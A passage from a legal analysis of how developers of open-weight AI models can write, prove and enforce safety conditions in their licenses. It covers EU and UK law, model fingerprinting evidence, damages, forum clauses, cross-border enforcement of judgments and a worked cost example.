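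| License term | Effect on the exemption under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial or research use only | Lost |
| No redistribution of the model or its components | Lost |
| Extra license needed above a number of users | Lost |
| Separate commercial license for particular uses | Lost |
| Credit the developer, or share under the same terms | Kept |
| No use for cyberattacks | Probably kept |
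| No disparaging others | Doubtful |
| No removing the model's safeguards | Doubtful |

The last three rows apply the Commission's general test because its guidelines don't mention these terms. A ban on cyberattacks targets a serious danger and applies to everyone. A ban on disparagement would cover harmless criticism, so it is hard to call proportionate. The guidelines allow safety terms that restrict *usage*, but they describe modification as a right to alter the model without restrictions, which is a problem for a ban on removing safeguards. A developer that wants the exemption should require services offered to the public to run a filter, instead of banning changes to the weights.

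Meta's Llama license would fail because of its 700-million-user limit, even if the Commission accepted its safety terms. The Commission allows reasonable checks on users' identity, but it treats requiring personal data in return for access as charging for the model, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Collecting a university email address to screen out attackers should be acceptable, but would not be if the developer also added the address to a marketing list.

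For a small model, losing the exemption mainly means more paperwork. A developer with a good safety reason for a condition shouldn't drop it just to avoid writing technical documentation.

### The UK offense covering a kind of model

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further than any other instrument so far, because a person could break it simply by having a file on their own computer. Section 72 of the Act adds a new offense in England and Wales, which a person commits by:

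- making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them; or
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so it is no defence to argue that weights are data and not software. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone produced an image.

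The offense targets specialized models, which the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes as "optimised" to create this material and not previously illegal in the UK. It should cover a small add-on file that adapts an ordinary image generator to produce the material, but not a general-purpose model that could produce it after misuse, because nobody made or adapted that model for this purpose.

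Someone who downloads the file from a stranger is liable even though they made no promise to anyone. They have a defense if they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defenses cover people who received the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, and people acting to prevent or investigate crime. A host isn't liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out. Company directors and managers who consent to the offense can be liable along with the company.

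The offense also applies to UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad, so a British citizen who trains such a model in Spain could face prosecution in England. This rule does not cover a Spanish citizen who does the same in Spain, although British prosecutors could argue that sending the file to someone in England counts as supplying it there.

The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), but in late August *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, the official online text of section 72, still marked the offense as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Anyone relying on it should check whether an order has since brought it into force. Osborne Clarke reports that the Act's parallel offense for tools that generate intimate images also applies to both individuals and companies.

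### Public rules or private terms

Henderson and Lemley think "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They object that private terms discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and give developers something like a copyright in material nobody owns. Developers write terms to suit themselves and users can't vote against them, whereas a legislature debates an offense in public and can add exceptions, as the UK did for people who are sent a file they didn't ask for.

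They also worry that officials will treat licenses as if they worked. In 2024, a US agency, the NTIA, asked whether open models could reduce equity in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and Meta cited Llama 2's acceptable use policy in its answer. In its report, the NTIA suggested that an agency could review and approve licenses before developers release their weights. Approval would improve the terms, but they would still bind only people who had agreed to them.

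Legislation is slow. California's Act passed in 2024, took effect almost two years later and needed rewriting within weeks. A developer can add a clause to its next license in an afternoon, but that does little against people the license doesn't bind. Prosecutors also sometimes don't need a new statute, as the San Francisco suit shows.

Statutes also differ by country. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the EU, the United States, China and the UK and found no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. A license can use the same wording in every country, but that doesn't help if the developer can't enforce it. The paper mentions the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Llama's license explicitly forbids. Meta had no practical way to enforce that ban.

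The most serious objection is that nobody can see what a person does with a model at home. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people usually get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach those companies. He thinks a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses wouldn't want them. He sees offshore companies and data centers as the main gap, and closing it would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

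MacCarthy's reply works for large models that need rented hardware, but not for the small image models that the UK offense targets. Even for small models, a statute has an advantage over a license. Police who suspect someone can get a warrant and search the computer, and finding the file may be enough to prove the UK offense. A developer that suspects a breach of contract can't search anyone's home, and usually has to show what the user did with the model.

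MacCarthy also wants governments to act before release. He proposes extending the US government's voluntary safety reviews to open-weight models, which the reviews apparently exclude, and banning any model that fails. This would put the duty on the developer, the one party the government can always identify, but it would do little about an approved model that someone later alters.

License terms are still useful, because parliaments are unlikely to legislate on every condition a developer might want, and some dangerous uses will stay legal for years. A developer can't change the terms a user has already accepted, but if those terms require the user to obey applicable law, as Llama's do, conduct that later becomes a crime also becomes a breach of contract.

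## Proving a breach and enforcing a judgment abroad

A developer with a binding contract still has to discover that someone broke a safety condition, prove it, and get an order that has some effect where that person lives or keeps their money. Each step can fail, and some are much harder against a foreign company or an anonymous user.

### Showing that a service runs the developer's weights

Fingerprinting methods test whether one model descends from another. They work best when the developer can inspect the suspect model's weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which methods that compare weights directly were nearly perfect. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's, while separately trained models have very different weights. A renamed copy posted for public download therefore gives the developer excellent evidence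 of its origin.

A company that sells an app usually keeps the weights on its own server, so the developer can only send prompts and study the answers. This is less reliable than examining the weights directly, because answers vary between attempts and a model's internal operations discard much of the information about its weights. Shao and colleagues try to recover some of that information with a method called ZeroPrint. It sends a prompt, sends it again with a few words replaced by others of similar meaning, and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content. From many such pairs, it estimates how strongly changes in the input affect the output, then compares that pattern with the one from the developer's own model.

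Shao and colleagues base ZeroPrint on a theoretical result about a single simplified unit of a network. They show that, under an approximation, the rate at which the unit's output changes carries more than four times as much information about its weight as the output itself. This is a good reason to measure changes, but it doesn't show how accurate the method is on a whole model. On a standard benchmark, ZeroPrint did better than earlier methods that rely on answers alone.

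A developer can get stronger evidence by planting a fingerprint in the model before release. Older methods train a model to give a secret reply to a secret question, but a host can defeat them by rewording prompts or filtering answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to organize its conclusions in one of the developer's secret patterns when it answers questions in one field, such as medical diagnosis. The pattern is in how the ideas relate to each other, so it remains even though the wording changes from answer to answer.

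To test a suspect service, the developer asks 100 ordinary questions in that field and counts the answers that match a pattern. Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model's answers would match at most 2.95 percent of the time. They set the threshold at 22 matches, which keeps the chance of wrongly identifying an unmarked model below one in 1,000. The method detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, including compressed and fine-tuned models, and produced no false matches. A rival method failed to detect its own fingerprint in a Llama model when the testers made the model's answers less random.

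These results come from fairly small text models, and a developer can't add a fingerprint to copies it has already released. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods designed to identify text models performed much worse on models that also process images, even with full access to the weights.

In a US federal court, the developer's expert would have to show that the method is reliable, and judges often ask about its error rate. A stated threshold is easier to defend than a general claim that two models sound alike. But the one-in-1,000 limit on false matches applies to each test separately. A developer that screens 1,000 unrelated services could expect up to one false match, so it should repeat the test with new questions and look for other evidence before it sues. The defendant will also want to see the secret patterns. The developer should ask the court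 to keep them confidential, because anyone who learns them can try to train them out of the model.

A match also may not prove a breach of the license. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on a fingerprinted model's answers can inherit the fingerprint, even when only 5 percent of the training examples come from the marked field. So the startup may have trained on the model's answers without copying its weights, which breaches the license only if the license covers distillation. Since every public download carries the same fingerprint, a match doesn't show where the startup got its copy or whether it accepted any terms.

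### How outsiders identified Kimi and DeepSeek

In March 2026, outsiders discovered without fingerprinting which released models two companies had built on. The companies had left the models' names where other people could read them.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records messages as they pass, and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor soon blocked this kind of inspection, but it confirmed the connection within hours. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.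 Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms the origin and describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code.

The match didn't lead to a claim for unauthorized use. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had at first met the license's attribution requirements. A developer that finds its model inside a product should therefore check for a separate commercial license, including one from a hosting partner, before it alleges a breach.

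The other case involved Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Its announcement of Rakuten AI 3.0 credited "the best from the open source community" but didn't name DeepSeek (Rakuten, 2026). The model page doesn't name DeepSeek either, but it gives the same size as DeepSeek V3, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active per token. Within hours of the release, developers found a DeepSeek V3 label in the model's configuration file, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). The technology blog KOCPC reported that the number of layers and other settings matched too. The values it lists, 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, match a configuration file for a DeepSeek V3 model on Hugging Face.

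The configuration file is strong evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but weaker evidence that it used DeepSeek's weights. In principle, a company could copy a published design and train new weights from scratch. Because Rakuten released its model, DeepSeek could settle the question by comparing the two models' weights.

DeepSeek would also need to show which version Rakuten had used. DeepSeek released the first V3 weights in December 2024 under its own license, which restricts uses, and an update in March 2025 under the permissive MIT license. Both have the same label in their configuration files, so the label can't be used to tell them apart. If Rakuten started from the update, there was no safety condition to break. KOCPC instead complained that Rakuten had removed the MIT license text.

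Someone deliberately breaking a license would probably rename the model, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a developer would catch that person. They do show how quickly evidence can disappear, so a developer that finds a label should immediately save the recorded traffic or the file, along with the date and the name of the person who captured it.

### Why private use leaves little to find

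Both companies offered something to the public, but as Cooley points out, a company can also run released weights entirely within its own systems. The developer then can't record any traffic or query a service. A fraudster who runs a model on a home computer might leave no evidence except the messages the model wrote, and a fingerprint test that needs answers to 100 chosen questions can't be applied to a single email.

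Identifying the model may not be enough to detect a breach. McDuff and colleagues note that automated code scanning can find projects that contain licensed material but is less effective at showing how people use it. They suggest better channels for public complaints, and methods such as fingerprinting and watermarking to trace models and their outputs. These tools would help most with public services, and wouldn't reveal, for example, that a company's security team had used the model to break into a competitor's network.

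The developer will usually depend on a victim, a police investigation or an employee to reveal the misuse. In the US, it can't sue everyone who downloaded the model and then use discovery to find out who breached the license, because the complaint must already contain facts that make a breach plausible. German courts give a claimant even less access to the other side's documents. A license could let the developer inspect a company's records, but few companies would agree to that for a free model.

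### Damages when the developer has lost nothing

Contract damages normally cover the losses of the party who sues. If a startup uses a free model to defraud 10,000 pensioners, the pensioners lose money, but the developer may lose nothing measurable. The developer could claim the cost of investigating and perhaps damage to its reputation, which is difficult to prove. Otherwise, a court might award it only nominal damages, such as one dollar.

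A developer that also sells its model can more easily prove its loss. In *Artifex v. Hancom*, a 2017 case in California, a software company that offered the same program under both the free GPL license and a paid license argued that the paid price could measure its loss. The court let the contract claim proceed. That measure works when a company uses a model commercially without paying, but not when someone uses it for fraud, because developers don't sell licenses for that. Courts sometimes make a defendant hand over the profits from a deliberate breach, but rarely in contract cases.

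The license can instead set the amount in advance. Courts call this liquidated damages, and they refuse to enforce it if the sum is really a penalty. The test depends on the governing law:

- In California, an agreed sum between businesses is valid unless the defendant shows that it was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. It should bear a reasonable relationship to the losses they could have expected. The rule for ordinary consumer contracts is stricter, and the sum is void unless the actual loss would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate.
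- In England, a court asks whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing directly.
- German law allows contractual penalties, which don't require proof of loss. A court can still strike down an excessive penalty in standard terms.

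The English test for agreed damages suits safety conditions best, because a developer has a legitimate interest in preventing cyberattacks with its model even if an attack costs it nothing. In California, the developer should base the agreed sum on the likely cost of investigating a breach, warning the people affected and dealing with regulators, and keep a record of how it chose that sum.

Setting a single sum for every breach is risky in any country, because a charge of $100,000 that applies equally to a missing license notice and an attack on a hospital looks like a penalty. In its 2024 terms, the social network X tied the charge for scraping to the amount scraped, at $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day. A model license could likewise set a small sum for a missing notice and a larger one for each day that a public service runs without the required filter. None of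 the licenses in the table below sets an agreed sum.

### Orders to stop and what termination achieves

A developer that cares about safety will usually want an injunction more than money. In a US federal court, it generally has to show that it faces irreparable harm, that damages would be inadequate, and that the order would serve the public interest without being unfairly harsh on the defendant. The developer's lack of measurable loss helps to show that damages are inadequate. But the defendant will reply that the harm falls on other people, and that a developer can't be badly hurt by the use of something it gave away.

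The developer can use evidence to show harm. For example, customers may have left because of the misuse, or a regulator may have opened an inquiry. A clause in which the user agrees that a breach would cause irreparable harm is worth including, although US courts don't have to accept it. English courts are more willing to enforce a promise not to do something and often don't require proof of damage. A German court can back its order with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, payable to the state.

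A US injunction binds the defendant, its employees and others who knowingly help it disobey. It doesn't bind someone who already has a copy of the weights and acts independently. The developer also has to detect any further breach by the defendant, which is no easier than detecting the first.

Termination is cheaper, since the developer only has to send a notice. But if the weights aren't copyrighted, revoking permission to use them achieves nothing by itself, and it might make things worse by ending the user's promises. Meta's Llama license partly avoids this by requiring the user to delete the model and stop using it after termination. But the clauses it lists as surviving termination cover warranty, liability and governing law, not the use restrictions. A developer should state that the bans on dangerous uses continue for as long as the user has the weights.

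### The absence of a test case

Developers have suspended some accounts, as Henderson and Lemley note, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have sued anyone for breaking a safety condition on released weights. Any estimate of how useful these conditions would be in court therefore relies on other kinds of cases.

The closest suit, which Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024, concerned a hosted service. Microsoft alleged that ten unnamed people had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and get around its safeguards. It relied mainly on computer misuse and related laws. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website used in the scheme, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft could investigate the stolen credentials and the website, but someone who misuses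 a downloaded model may leave neither.

Suing where the defendant is based avoids having to enforce a judgment abroad. Meta did this in June 2025, when it sued in Hong Kong to stop the company behind the CrushAI "nudify" apps from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. That case was about Meta's advertising rules, not Llama's license.

### Governing law and forum clauses

A governing-law clause sets which law applies to a dispute, and a forum clause sets which court hears it. Five current or recent licenses show the main approaches. Google's newest Gemma models and DeepSeek's newer releases use standard open-source licenses instead.

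| License | Governing law | Courts | Effect against a company in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | California | California, exclusively | A German court must recognize the judgment under German law |
| Gemma before version 4 | California | Santa Clara County, California, exclusively | Same as Llama |
| Mistral Research License | France | Paris, exclusively | EU law makes the judgment enforceable without a separate recognition case |
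| DeepSeek's own license | Mainland China | DeepSeek's home courts, exclusively | German law applies, with more doubt about reciprocity |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | None stated | None stated | The developer can sue in Germany, where the court decides which law applies |

A US court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. A user consents to jurisdiction by accepting a license with a valid forum clause. The Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), although it was printed on a passenger's ticket and nobody had negotiated it. A person who never accepted the license hasn't consented, so the developer must show that the person's conduct is sufficiently connected to the place where the developer sues. If a startup in Poland downloads a stranger's copy of the weights and serves only Polish customers, a California court probably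 has no power over it.

A contract claim arises under state law, so it doesn't automatically qualify for federal court. A federal court can hear it if the parties are from different states, or one is foreign, but the amount in dispute normally has to exceed $75,000. This is easier to show if the contract validly sets a sum payable for breach. Otherwise, the developer may have to sue in state court or persuade the federal court that the injunction it seeks is worth more than $75,000.

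Consumers in the EU can usually insist on being sued in their home country, so neither Meta's clause nor Mistral's could force a German hobbyist to defend a case abroad. A choice of foreign law also wouldn't remove the hobbyist's mandatory consumer protections under German law.

An exclusive jurisdiction clause also limits the developer. Under Llama's terms, a German company could object if Meta sued it in Germany, where a court order would have the most effect. A developer that expects to enforce its conditions abroad should reserve the right to sue where the user is based.

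### Recognition of court judgments abroad

A court order has no automatic force in another country. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to recognize many of each other's civil judgments without reconsidering the merits. It took effect in September 2023 for Ukraine and the EU except Denmark, and has since taken effect for Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania and Montenegro. The Hague Conference lists later additions. The United States signed in 2022 but hasn't ratified, and China hasn't signed. The convention therefore doesn't help Meta enforce a California judgment in Germany, or DeepSeek enforce a Hangzhou judgment in London.

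The convention has gaps even between members. It excludes intellectual property disputes, so a copyright judgment wouldn't qualify but an ordinary contract judgment could, which makes the lack of copyright a slight advantage here. It also excludes interim orders, so a developer can't use it to enforce an emergency injunction abroad. A court can also refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss, which could affect a sum agreed in the contract.

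The 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements covers exclusive forum clauses, which don't by themselves bring a judgment within the 2019 convention. Members of the 2005 convention include the EU, the UK and Singapore, so a developer whose clause chooses the Paris courts could use it to enforce a judgment against a British company. It excludes consumer contracts, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

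Where no treaty applies, the local court decides under its own rules whether to enforce a foreign judgment. A German court will check whether the US court had jurisdiction by German standards, whether the defendant received proper notice in time to respond, whether US courts recognize German judgments, and whether enforcement would violate basic principles of German law. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensatory part of a California award but refused to enforce the punitive damages. A defendant could argue that an agreed sum of $100,000 for a harmless breach is similar to punitive damages. The developer would answer that German law also allows contractual penalties, which is a good argument if the sum is moderate.

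English courts can treat a US money judgment as a debt if the defendant agreed to the US court's jurisdiction, but they don't enforce foreign injunctions this way. Chinese courts require a treaty or reciprocity to recognize a foreign judgment, and have recognized some US money judgments since 2017. If the aim is to stop someone from running a dangerous service, filing a new suit in that person's country is often better than relying on a foreign judgment.

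### Arbitration under the New York Convention

A license can send disputes to a private arbitrator instead. The 1958 New York Convention requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, China, Germany and the UK, to enforce foreign arbitration awards. None of the five licenses uses arbitration, but it is the most obvious way for a US developer to get a ruling it can enforce in Germany or China.

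A court can refuse an award only on limited grounds. The main ones are that:

- the parties had no valid arbitration agreement;
- the losing side had no proper notice or chance to present its case;
- the arbitrator decided something outside the agreement or followed the wrong procedure;
- a court in the country of the arbitration has set the award aside; or
- the local law doesn't allow arbitration of the dispute, or enforcement would violate public policy.

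Under the New York Convention, a court can't refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award merely because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. But the convention requires an agreement in writing, and not every court will accept a click on a download page as one. German law requires consumers to sign an arbitration agreement in a separate document, or with an equivalent electronic signature, so a clickwrap wouldn't bind a hobbyist there. Arbitration works much better with a signed agreement with a company.

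Arbitrators also can't give orders to people who never accepted the arbitration clause or punish someone who ignores an order, so the developer would still need a court in either case. Arbitration can be expensive for a small claim, because the parties pay the arbitrators as well as their lawyers.

### A worked example with three defendants

Suppose a license sets agreed damages of $100,000 for running a public service without a required filter. The developer sues in California and suspects a US company, a German company and an anonymous user of doing this. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the four gives the chance of collecting. The defenses include preemption and the argument that the agreed sum is a penalty.

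The developer spends $10,000 investigating each suspect. It spends another $70,000 on a lawsuit only if it identifies the defendant, and $30,000 on enforcement in Germany only if it wins.

| | US company | German company | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the defendant | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Prove assent | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Survive the defenses | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Collect the money | 90% | 50% | 30% |
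| Overall chance | 38.88% | 21.6% | 0.45% |
| Expected recovery | $38,880 | $21,600 | $450 |
| Expected costs | $66,000 | $78,960 | $13,500 |
| Expected result | –$27,120 | –$57,360 | –$13,050 |

The developer expects to lose money in all three cases. To break even, it would need valid agreed damages of about $170,000 against the US company, $366,000 against the German company and $3 million against the anonymous user. A court would be more likely to reject sums that large as penalties, which would lower the developer's chance of overcoming the defenses.

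In a suit against the US company, the company's defenses reduce the developer's expected recovery the most. If the developer were certain to overcome them, its expected recovery would rise to $64,800, almost enough to cover its costs. Certainty about any other step would add less than $10,000. The developer should therefore focus on writing a narrow clause and setting a defensible sum. A clause making the loser pay the winner's legal fees would hardly help, because California law lets whichever side wins use it. If each side spent $70,000, the fee clause would improve the developer's expected result by only about $1,500.

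Collection is the weakest step against the German company. If an arbitration clause raised the chance of collecting from 50 to 80 percent, the expected recovery would rise from $21,600 to $34,560, before any extra fees. Suing in Germany might work better still, since US copyright preemption wouldn't be an issue under German law. If the chance of surviving the defenses rose to 70 percent and the chance of collecting to 90 percent, the expected recovery would be $45,360, more than against the US company. However, Llama's license gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction, which would be an obstacle to suing in Germany.

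Recovering money from an anonymous user depends almost entirely on identifying them. A US developer can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order a host to reveal account details, but a false name and a disposable email address may not reveal who the user is. Perfect proof that the user agreed to the terms would raise the expected recovery only from $450 to $900, while certainty of identifying the user would raise it to $9,000. Even that wouldn't cover the cost of the lawsuit, partly because an individual may have no money to collect.

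A developer might sue the US company anyway to make it restore the filter. In this example, the developer has a 43 percent chance of winning a judgment, which could include an injunction, at an expected net cost of about $27,000. A large developer might accept that cost to stop a dangerous service with many users. For the anonymous user, it would do better to report the account to the host than to sue.
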